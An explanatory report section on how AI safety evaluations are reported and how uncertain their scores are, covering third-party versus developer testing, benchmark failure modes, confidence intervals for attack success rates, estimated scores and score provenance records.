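Sensitive content gets the most attention from both developers and third parties, and is the category closest to what safety benchmarks such as HarmBench measure. One developer said in an interview that sensitive content is easier to define than the other categories. Another interviewee said that companies worry that toxic output could damage their reputation. Fewer than one in five developer reports mention privacy. Third parties can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. For example, they published nothing on what developers paid their data workers, which only the developers know.

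The difference between the release reports' average of 0.77 and the third-party average of 2.64 overstates how much better outsiders report. Reuel and colleagues found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each kind of impact, so those sources nearly always had something to report. A release report received a 0 for every subject it left out. The published averages allow a fairer comparison on sensitive content. The half of release reports that mentioned it averaged about 1.8, and the third-party results about 2.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but the gap is about half as large.

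The ratings measure how much detail a source gives, so a poor test described in detail can still rate highly. The study excluded evaluations that developers arranged with organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, because those focus on dangers such as biological weapons. Its results therefore don't show how well developers report on the most severe risks.

Developers now report less detail in some areas than they used to. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. In one of ten interviews, a developer said that companies run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, results are often missing because of business priorities, and anyone estimating scores should not assume that the gaps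 are random.

Third-party evaluations also have gaps, because evaluators mostly test popular models from the United States and China. A less popular model may have no third-party results, and its developer may not have published any either.

### What outside evaluators gain and what they may lack

The main argument for outside evaluation is that developers have an interest in the result. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". This can bias a score even if nobody cheats, because the developer decides how hard to look for problems and which results to publish.

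Developers accept much of this argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that such assessments can supply independent methods and extra expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate".

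An outside evaluation isn't necessarily better than a developer's own. Outside auditors rarely see the training data, code or internal documents that could explain a result, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of a paper by Brundage and colleagues. A developer can also test a model with its filters switched off, which an outsider may be unable to do.

Some evaluators get more access by agreement. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Access to the final candidates matters because results for an early version may no longer apply once training has finished.

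Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer's goodwill for access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's safety policy 25% on its commitment to have third parties replicate evaluations. The policy promises outside testing only if OpenAI judges it necessary and "when available and feasible". The score applies to the written commitment, and a company may do more in practice. However, a company that can refuse access can also avoid evaluators it expects to be critical.

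An outside evaluator may also test something different from the product people use. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that auditors tend to examine models in isolation. A company's chat service may add a system prompt, filters and tools that the tested version lacks. Filters would make the service safer than the evaluator's score suggests, while tools could make it more dangerous. The developer knows the full configuration, but its score describes the deployed product only if the developer tested that configuration.

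Another possible weakness is *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. An evaluator who does this badly can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. That approach may miss what a model can do with tools and time to work on a task. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* therefore calls for assessments to disclose the system tested, the elicitation methods and the resources available.

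FAR.AI's leaderboard gives an idea of how much expertise matters. Attacks that its experts put together against Grok 4.5 were about 12 times as likely as random combinations to be universal jailbreaks. Some outside evaluators, such as FAR.AI, have this expertise, but a university team with a small budget might find far fewer weaknesses. A low attack success rate from such a team is weaker evidence of safety than the same rate from experts.

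Funding can also limit evaluators' independence. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support for evaluators is unpredictable and too small. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help to start. Pooling the money would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator for a bad result. But evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so their independence would depend heavily on who decided how to spend the fund.

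Evaluators who are independent of the developer can still have a stake in the result. A company that sells protection for AI models benefits when models look vulnerable, and researchers who publish a new attack benefit when it succeeds often. These incentives don't make their results wrong, but they are a reason to ask what the evaluator stood to gain, as with a developer's score.

Outside evaluators also keep some details secret, sometimes for good reasons. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold material such as successful attacks and questions about weapons. Publishing this material could help attackers, and developers could train on the questions. But without it, other researchers can't fully check the score.

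Developers could give their private tests to an outside organisation. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, suggests that such an organisation could run each test on models from many companies and share the results without revealing the questions. The tests would benefit from the developers' expertise, and every model would be tested under the same conditions. However, each developer would still have written its own test's questions, and might have chosen ones that its own models handle well.

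### How reliable the benchmarks themselves are

A developer and an outsider can agree on a score and both be misled by a flawed benchmark. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, built BenchRisk, which scores how well benchmarks guard against this. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could lead someone to a wrong decision about a model. They also listed 196 precautions that could reduce those risks.

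Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, which experts estimated. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and its risk is

risk = severity × likelihood.

Precautions reduce a problem's severity, its likelihood or both, and a benchmark gets points for the risk they remove. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting a model until it scores well. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts such runs, and they estimate that this cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. If a benchmark has several precautions against the same problem, each one reduces the risk left after the previous ones.

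The points count towards five separate scores from 0 to 100. *Longevity* is how well the benchmark stays reliable over time, and *correctness* is freedom from bias. *Comprehensiveness* is how fully the benchmark covers its claimed scope, *consistency* is freedom from random variation, and *intelligibility* is how well users can understand the results. The table gives the scores of GPQA and four safety benchmarks. BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam are part of HELM Safety.

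| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| AIRBench | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 34 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 | 30 |

Longevity is the most common weakness, and 24 of the 26 benchmarks score below 30 on it. Most of the benchmarks come from academic researchers, who publish their questions so that others can repeat the test. Developers can then train on those questions, by accident or on purpose, and scores rise without the model really improving. A second run on the same questions would not reveal this. If GPQA's questions had leaked into a model's training data, the developer's score and Epoch AI's would still agree because both would be too high.

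Coverage is another common problem. Sixteen of the benchmarks had no safeguard against defining their task more broadly than they could adequately test. A model could therefore score well on a "safety" benchmark that tests only a small part of what readers understand by "safety".

BenchRisk's scores are expert judgements. When five of the researchers separately assessed BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, and their overall agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.53). At least one member of the team also helped create BBQ and AILuminate, the top scorer. The scores are based on the precautions that a benchmark's creators have taken, and nobody has yet shown that people who rely on high-scoring benchmarks make fewer mistakes. A gap as large as the one between AILuminate and AnthropicRedTeam probably reflects a real difference in precautions, but a gap of a few points could come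 from differences in the reviewers' judgement.

The precautions that improve longevity can make outside checking harder. AILuminate's creators keep its judge private because a developer who had it could use it to filter a model's replies and get a perfect score. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the grading without the creators' help. McGregor and colleagues recommend such precautions for benchmarks meant to inform real decisions, where a developer has the most to gain from an inflated score. They don't think every benchmark should become less open, since open ones are more useful for research.

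## How uncertain a score is, and comparing an estimate with a measurement

An attack success rate (ASR) of 10% estimated from other benchmarks can easily be four times less precise than one measured on 400 requests, though the two look the same in a table. To judge whether a gap between two scores reflects a real difference, a reader needs an *error budget*, which lists what could have made each score wrong, by how much, and whether more testing would reduce the error. For safety scores, the list includes the choice of test items, randomness in the replies, the judge, the wording of the prompts and systematic bias. An estimated score also has prediction error.

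### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a few of the requests that its creators could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the score on the whole population, and the *standard error* is the typical distance between the two. For an ASR of p, measured on n unrelated items with one reply to each,

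standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a rate of 10% on 400 items, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 7.1% to 12.9%.

This formula already allows for randomness in the replies, so there is no need to add that separately. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into a part that comes from differences between items and a part that comes from differences between replies to the same item. Adding items reduces both parts, while collecting more replies per item reduces only the second. In an example where the model's chance of success on each item is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two replies per item cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds.

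Setting the temperature to 0 may not help either, and can make the score a less precise estimate for the wider population. A model that gives the harmful answer 60% of the time at a normal temperature may give it every time at 0. Each item then counts as a complete success or failure, and in a true/false version of Miller's example the smallest achievable variance triples. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that at higher temperatures two scores from the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

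### Related items

Ten versions of the same request tell an evaluator less than ten unrelated requests. Survey statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. If 400 requests come in groups of ten and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The standard error for a 10% rate rises from 1.5 points to 2.1, and the 400 requests are worth about 210 unrelated ones.

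The correction can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that it tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when school mathematics problems are generated from shared templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points; with 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

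A common remedy is to resample whole groups from the test results and measure how much the score varies. With ten templates, this raised the 51% to only 85%, because ten are too few to show how much templates differ. Qiu did better by taking ρ from results on other questions, which brought the figure for these problems to between 93% and 98%.

The size of ρ depends heavily on the test. It was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but typically about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project. For the coding tasks, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict how much more widely a typical new system's scores would spread if the test were concentrated on a few projects.

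Safety benchmarks have groups too, such as requests that share an attack template, but not every grouping calls for a correction. When Qiu grouped another set of mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, the formula predicted a large effect, but the effect disappeared once every draw contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties. Similarly, a safety benchmark with a fixed share of copyright requests doesn't necessarily need a correction just because those requests are harder for models.

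### What more items can and cannot reduce

The table gives rough sizes for the main errors. The figures come from different models and tests, and are mostly useful for showing which errors are large. The ranges for repeated runs and different harnesses are from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who give them for benchmarks in general.

| Source of error | Rough size in points | Do more items reduce it? | What else reduces it |
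|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 1.5, for a 10% rate on 400 items | Yes | Avoiding related items |
| Randomness in replies | 1 to 3 between runs | Yes | More replies per item |
| Judge's instructions | About 4 | No | Checking against human labels |
| Prompt wording | Up to about 5 for a paraphrase | Only if they vary the wording | Several wordings of each request |
| Harness and settings | More than 5 | No | One set-up for every model |
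| Prediction | About 7 | No, unless they come from the missing test | Running part of the missing test |
| Systematic bias | Usually unknown | No | An independent run |

The figure for the judge's instructions comes from Zhang's experiment, which tested 12 versions of the instructions. Across those versions, the gap between a model's lowest and highest harmful-response rates averaged 13.4 points. Twelve random draws from a normal distribution typically span about 3.3 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 4 points.

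The total of independent random errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. A sampling error of 1.5 points and a judge error of 4.1 give a total of √(1.5² + 4.1²), or 4.4 points. Testing 4,000 items instead of 400 reduces the sampling error to 0.5, but the total only falls to 4.1. An interval based on the binomial formula includes only the sampling error, so it would shrink by two thirds and make the score look far more precise than it is.

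Correcting for the judge's mistakes increases the sampling error. In the earlier Cedar example, the standard error rises from 0.76 points to 0.90, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

A systematic bias pushes scores in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. If developers withhold weak results, collecting more published scores makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too favourable.

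Errors that two scores share tend to cancel when a reader compares them. If a strict judge adds 4 points to both models' rates, the gap stays the same. The gap in a standardised run can therefore be more trustworthy than either score, although the errors cancel only partly when the judge treats the two models' replies differently.

### Rates near zero

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The approximation is poor when there are only a few failures. If a model passes all 400 requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the model could still fail on other requests.

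*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the interval can also extend below zero. This happens for any rate between zero and about 0.95% with 400 items, or between zero and about 16% with 20 items.

Bowyer and colleagues also generated thousands of artificial test results with known true rates. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the intervals are much less reliable for very safe models. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so intervals from such tests can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

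For a single model and unrelated items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. It moves the centre of the range slightly towards 50% and never has zero width. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation, and is usually a little wider than it needs to be. The table compares the three for a test of 400 requests.

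| Harmful replies | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 0.92% |
| 2 | −0.2% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| 40 | 7.1% to 12.9% | 7.4% to 13.3% | 7.2% to 13.4% |

Miller recommends the normal interval. The choice of interval makes little difference with 40 failures, but it matters a lot with two or none. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the normal interval remained unreliable on small tests even after correcting for related items.

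When a test finds no failures, the upper limit has a simple form. The chance that a model with a true rate of p passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. If a model gives no harmful replies to 400 requests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 0.75%, or about one in 133. The table's limits for no failures are slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end rather than 5%.

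The rule also assumes that the judge would have detected any failure. If the judge detects only half of the harmful replies, the upper limit doubles to 1.5%.

### What a clean result can prove

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about a model. The method compares two possibilities, that the model's harm rate is p or that it is a fraction r of that. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, for a developer that claims to have halved the rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower one:

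likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't favour either rate, and a ratio of 0.1 means the result divides the odds of the higher rate by ten.

Suppose a reader thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and the model then gives no harmful response to 520 requests, the size of AdvBench. That result is 0.07 times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 0.5% rate, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio would be 0.77, and the probability would fall only to 44%.

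A clean test needs about −ln τ/(p(1 − r)) requests to reach a chosen ratio τ. The table gives Kaur's figures for r = 0.5.

| What a clean test should achieve | Requests needed at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
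| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a harm that is one-tenth as common takes about ten times as many requests. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such harms evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence. The paper doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has reliable measurements of the rates.

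The strength of evidence needed depends on the cost of a mistake. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that it is unsafe start at O, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of

τ = 1/(L × O).

If the odds are even and a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01, and the bottom row of the table gives the numbers required.

Kaur applied these calculations to eight safety benchmarks with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven of them have enough items for a result with no failures to meet the table's 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough at 0.1%. A model that produced harm once in 1,000 requests would have a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench with no failures.

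A benchmark can be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is low but too small to show which of two models is safer. A benchmark of HarmBench's size would detect a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 18.7% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 requests per model.

This audit covers the size of the benchmarks, not their quality. The harm rates are assumptions, and two of the eight don't measure attack success. Related items would make the results worse by increasing the chance that an unsafe model passes.

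Kaur also reviewed nine public documents in which developers report safety results, and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a problematic response to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But each prompt had five responses, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were problematic. The rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences, could be lower.

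Kaur found that, at a harm rate of 1% and with 520 requests, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model would produce about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. A single failure still matters because, if it is reproducible, it is strong evidence that the model can produce the harm at all, a question on which a clean result provides almost no evidence.

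Skilled testing can provide more evidence than a larger benchmark. Suppose a red team's campaign would defeat 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, which Kaur equates to about 4,400 clean requests at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also defeat 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, but because the strength of the evidence depends on them, evaluators should also try their attacks on models already known to be unsafe and on models they consider acceptable. A campaign in which an expert adapts each prompt to the last reply counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

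A limit from any of these calculations applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### An 8-point gap

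Suppose two invented models, Pine and Spruce, have ASRs of 10% and 18%, both from the same standardised run of 400 requests. Their standard errors are 1.5 and 1.9 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.5² + 1.9²), or about 2.4 points. The z-score is 8/2.4, or about 3.3, which is well above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the gap is clear.

The comparison can be even more precise if results are available for each request. Both models received the same requests, so an unusually hard selection affects both, and Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the models on each request. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, z rises from 3.3 to about 4.6.

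Now suppose nobody has tested Spruce, and its 18% is an estimate with the 4.6-point median error that BenchPress had on hidden scores. If the errors follow a normal curve, half of them lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation is 4.6/0.674, or about 6.8 points. The standard error of the gap is then √(1.5² + 6.8²), or about 7.0 points, and z is about 1.1. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

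Testing Pine on more requests would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Spruce's score. Even if Pine's score were exact, z would rise only to 1.2. Spruce also has no individual results to match with Pine's.

The table extends the calculation to other pairs of scores. The second row uses the rough judge error of 4.1 points for each model.

| Scores compared | Standard error of the gap | z for an 8-point gap | Smallest clear gap |
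|---|---|---|---|
| Two measurements from one standardised run | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Two measurements with different judge instructions | 6.2 | 1.3 | 12.1 |
| A measurement and an estimate | 7.0 | 1.1 | 13.7 |
| Two estimates | 9.6 | 0.8 | 18.9 |

Two measured scores from different sources can therefore be almost as hard to compare as a measurement and an estimate. The first row is much better because both models took the same test.

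If the reader knows nothing else about the two models, a z-score of 1.1 means there is about an 87% chance that Pine is the safer one. That might be enough to decide which model to test first, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that Pine is safer.

The calculation probably understates the estimate's uncertainty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few very large errors would dominate an average, so the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 6.8 would give a 90% range about 22 points wide, but BenchPress's range is 27 points wide. Matching that range would take a standard deviation of about 8.2, which would lower z to 1.0.

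A single standard deviation doesn't adequately describe the largest errors. Grok 4's HarmBench score was 55 points below the average of its other four HELM Safety scores. If the standard deviation is 6.8, that is an error of about eight standard deviations, which would almost never happen under a normal distribution.

The 4.6-point error also comes mostly from ability benchmarks, so 6.8 points is a placeholder until someone measures the error on the safety test in question.

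### Estimates in the Artificial Analysis index

People who reuse an estimated score can leave out the label that marks it as an estimate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several ability benchmarks. In 2025 it labelled the index scores of some models, especially older ones, "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)".

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses some of those scores to estimate how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published it in December 2025. For each of several levels on the index, the author fitted a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computing power. The computing power needed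 fell by a factor of 16 or 60 each year, depending on how the author combined the lines. An earlier study of the first stage of training had found a factor of about 3.

The author disclosed the problem in an appendix to the full post on the forum LessWrong. Artificial Analysis's data interface didn't clearly mark the estimates, and the author had not removed them by hand. It was unclear how the company produced them, and they might be unreliable. The author wanted to give less weight to the ability levels that depended on them, but didn't know which scores were estimates.

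A commenter objected that this could be a significant issue and deserved more attention in the post, because the early parts of the trend lines came from a source nobody knew anything about. The author agreed that it could be significant but was less concerned, because the estimated scores generally looked reasonable and the results were similar without the older models. Starting the data in July 2024, when most scores came from Artificial Analysis's own tests, gave factors of about 17 and 71 instead of 16 and 60.

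The second reason is stronger. A score can look reasonable and still be several points out, and an error that small can change whether a model counts as reaching a level on the index. In one version of the analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the 50-point level because it scored 49.9, which the company's website rounded to 50. However, the headline result didn't depend much on the older scores when the analysis was re-run. The author's range for the yearly factor was already very wide, from 2 to 200, so the estimates probably did little damage. They could have done much more in a study that compared two of the older models directly.

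The current version of the index combines nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists each one's weight, number of questions and number of repeats, and commits the company to testing all models under identical conditions. Readers can use such details to work out how one uncertain component affects the total. For example, in an index of five equally weighted tests, replacing one result with an estimate that has a standard deviation of 6.8 points would add an error of about 1.4 points to the overall score, which would make the order of two models a point apart unreliable.

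### When an estimate is good enough

An estimate is most useful when a measurement will follow. An evaluator with 20 untested models and enough money to test five can start with those that have the worst estimated scores or the widest ranges. If an estimate is wrong, the test will reveal it. But a model with a misleadingly good estimate could go untested, so the evaluator should choose some of the five at random.

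Estimates can also help check measured scores. If a developer reports an attack success rate of 2% and the estimate is 30%, the developer may have used a more lenient judge, someone may have copied the number wrongly, or the model may have unusually good safeguards. The estimate can't show which explanation is right, but the gap is a reason to check the reported score.

A company choosing a model for a low-risk task could use estimates to draw up a shortlist if the gaps between scores are large. By the figures above, a measurement and an estimate should differ by at least 14 points, and two estimates by at least 19. These thresholds would be higher if the errors had heavier tails.

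Evaluators should not use an estimate to certify that a model is below a risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is an ASR of 5%, the estimate is 2%, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The 95% upper limit is then 2 + 1.645 × 6.8, or about 13%. Even an estimate of 0% would have an upper limit of 11%, so no estimate with errors of this size could show that the model meets the threshold. A real test of 59 unrelated requests with no successful attacks would bring the upper limit just below 5% for requests of that kind, if the judge was reliable.

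An estimate based on ability scores would also miss an unusual failure like the invented model Yew's. In Kaur's terms, the likelihood ratio for that kind of failure is 1, so a reassuring estimate is no evidence that it hasn't happened.

Even a measured score may not be enough when the threshold is very low. Showing that a model produces a certain harm less than once in 10,000 requests would take a test of about 30,000 unrelated requests in which the harm never occurred. That is 14 times as many requests as in the largest benchmark in Kaur's audit. A developer that can't run such a test needs other evidence, such as controlled trials of how much the model helps people attempt harmful tasks.

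## How to record and label where a number came from

Readers can judge how uncertain a score is only if its publisher recorded how it was produced. This record, called the score's *provenance*, should let readers find the original result and check whether the score can fairly be compared with another.

### The fields that make a score traceable

| Field | Error that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Kind of score: measured or estimated | An estimate treated as a test result |
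| Exact model version | A result for an older model under the same name |
| Access route: developer's service, another host or a downloaded copy | A host's filter or technical fault mistaken for the model's behaviour |
| Date of the test, and date of copying | An old result presented as new |
| Benchmark version and list of items | Two scores based on different questions |
| Number of items | A gap too small for the test to detect |
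| Harness, with its version and settings | A difference that comes from the software |
| Prompts, including any system prompt | A cautious system prompt that ordinary users won't have |
| Judge and its instructions | A stricter or more lenient standard of harm |
| Attempts allowed per item | A one-try rate compared with a best-of-many rate |
| Metric and its direction | An attack success rate read as a safety score |
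| Who ran the test | A developer's own result taken for an outside check |
| Who paid for it | A funder's interest in the result |
| Source address | Copies of one result counted as several tests |
| For an estimate: method and version | A change in the score that comes from a new formula |
| For an estimate: inputs | A safety estimate based only on ability scores, or on other estimates |
| For an estimate: interval | A ranking that the estimate is too imprecise to support |

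Two scores can be impossible to reconcile if the record leaves out the harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's early model LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The gap came from using different harnesses.

Batzner and colleagues also re-ran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models and compared each item's result with the one HELM had published. On a product-matching test, both runs had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers but no questions in common. A software library had changed the order of the rows in a data table, so the same sampling procedure picked different products. The team found the mismatch by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from each item's text that change if the text changes. Checking only the benchmark's name and item count would have missed it.

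On a reasoning test, HELM's published answers from Pythia-6.9B were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low but positive score. Each original answer began with a line break, which the settings treated as the end of the reply. The original run apparently went through an outside hosting service, while the new one used a local copy of the model. In a safety test, a fault like this could make a model look perfectly safe, because a blank reply contains nothing harmful.

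The recorded number of attempts can also be wrong. HELM's settings for a test of factual knowledge specified five answers per question, but the stored results contained only one. Evaluators should keep the model's replies as well as the settings, so that others can check whether the run matched its description.

A reader can know who ran a test without knowing who paid for it. An outside laboratory hired by the developer and one funded by a public grant could both count as third parties, but only the first risks losing a customer over a bad result.

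The source address should lead to the original result, not to a page that repeats it. In the earlier example, a link from the rival's table to Larch's release report would show that both scores of 0.91 came from the same test.

### Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards and EvalCards

Three recent projects offer standard ways to keep such records. Two of them have confusingly similar names.

| | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards | EvalCards |
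|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Data files in a shared repository | Interactive website | Short report on one model |
| Who supplies the information | Anyone with results, often through conversion software | Software that combines existing collections | The model's developer |
| What it covers | One test run per record | Results for the same model and benchmark from different sources | The main tests of one model |
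| Distinctive feature | Can store every prompt and reply | Warns of missing settings and conflicting scores | Includes outside risk assessments |

Every Eval Ever held more than 200,000 results by May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record must include its creation date, but the test date is optional, so a new record can contain an old result without showing its age. The project's rules forbid editing a record after the repository accepts it. A correction becomes a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with the reason for its retraction. Anyone who quoted the old figure can therefore find out what happened to it.

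Many of the fields needed to interpret a score are usually blank. In 98% of results, the service the evaluator used to access the model is missing or unknown. That figure mostly reflects a few very large sources, since 71% of the records come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. When the repository's 31 source formats are weighted equally, an average of 27% of results include the service and 23% include the temperature.

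None of the top-level fields that Batzner and colleagues list marks a score as an estimate or names who paid for the test. The format separates results of a direct run from results copied from a paper or leaderboard, but an estimate copied from a leaderboard would be grouped with copied measurements. This could easily happen, because the repository imports Artificial Analysis's indices. Contributors can label a score as an estimate in a free-form field, but software that reads only the standard fields would miss that label.

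*Evaluation Cards* adds information about benchmarks and models to these records and displays warnings about gaps. Its technical view lists the missing settings, and its plain-language view explains the consequence, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The scheme labels a score *first-party-only* if every record of it comes from the model's developer, and *multi-party* if it has more than one record. However, the multi-party label is described as showing whether anyone else reported the score. If a developer publishes one result in both a blog post and a technical report, and each becomes a record, the score gets both labels. A score could also become multi-party because a rival copied it, even if nobody had run a second test. Counting the separate organisations that ran the test would fix both problems.

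The formula for disagreement between parties groups records by type of party, such as first-party or third-party. It therefore counts two outside laboratories with very different results as one party and misses the disagreement between them. A separate check for differences in set-up might still detect it, but only if the records include the settings.

*Evaluation Cards* finds that 96.5% of scores lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum reply length. Every result from an agent benchmark lacks a description of the agent's plan and limits. The median benchmark has about three of the scheme's 28 documentation fields (10.7%). This figure is low partly because the collection had a matching benchmark description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

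Only 0.8% of safety results are first-party-only, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. The difference may reflect which results people have added to the collection. Developers publish many safety results in long reports, and the percentages leave out any that nobody has entered.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a template for developers to publish with a model. It lists the languages tested, the scores with their metrics and prompting methods, and any outside risk assessments. The team tried to fill it in for three models from public documents:

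- **OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct:** The only safety result was an average of 80.6 across six datasets. Scores of 90 on five datasets and 34 on the sixth would give about the same average, so the figure could hide a serious weakness.
- **Qwen3-4B-Base:** The team found no safety results. The release post reported training in 119 languages without making clear which ones the developer had tested, and the team could trace 63 through the benchmarks. Six of the 11 ability scores had no stated metric.
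- **Gemini Flash 2.0:** None of the 13 ability scores had a stated metric or a clear prompting method. Google's release post described an internal safety review but gave no results from it.

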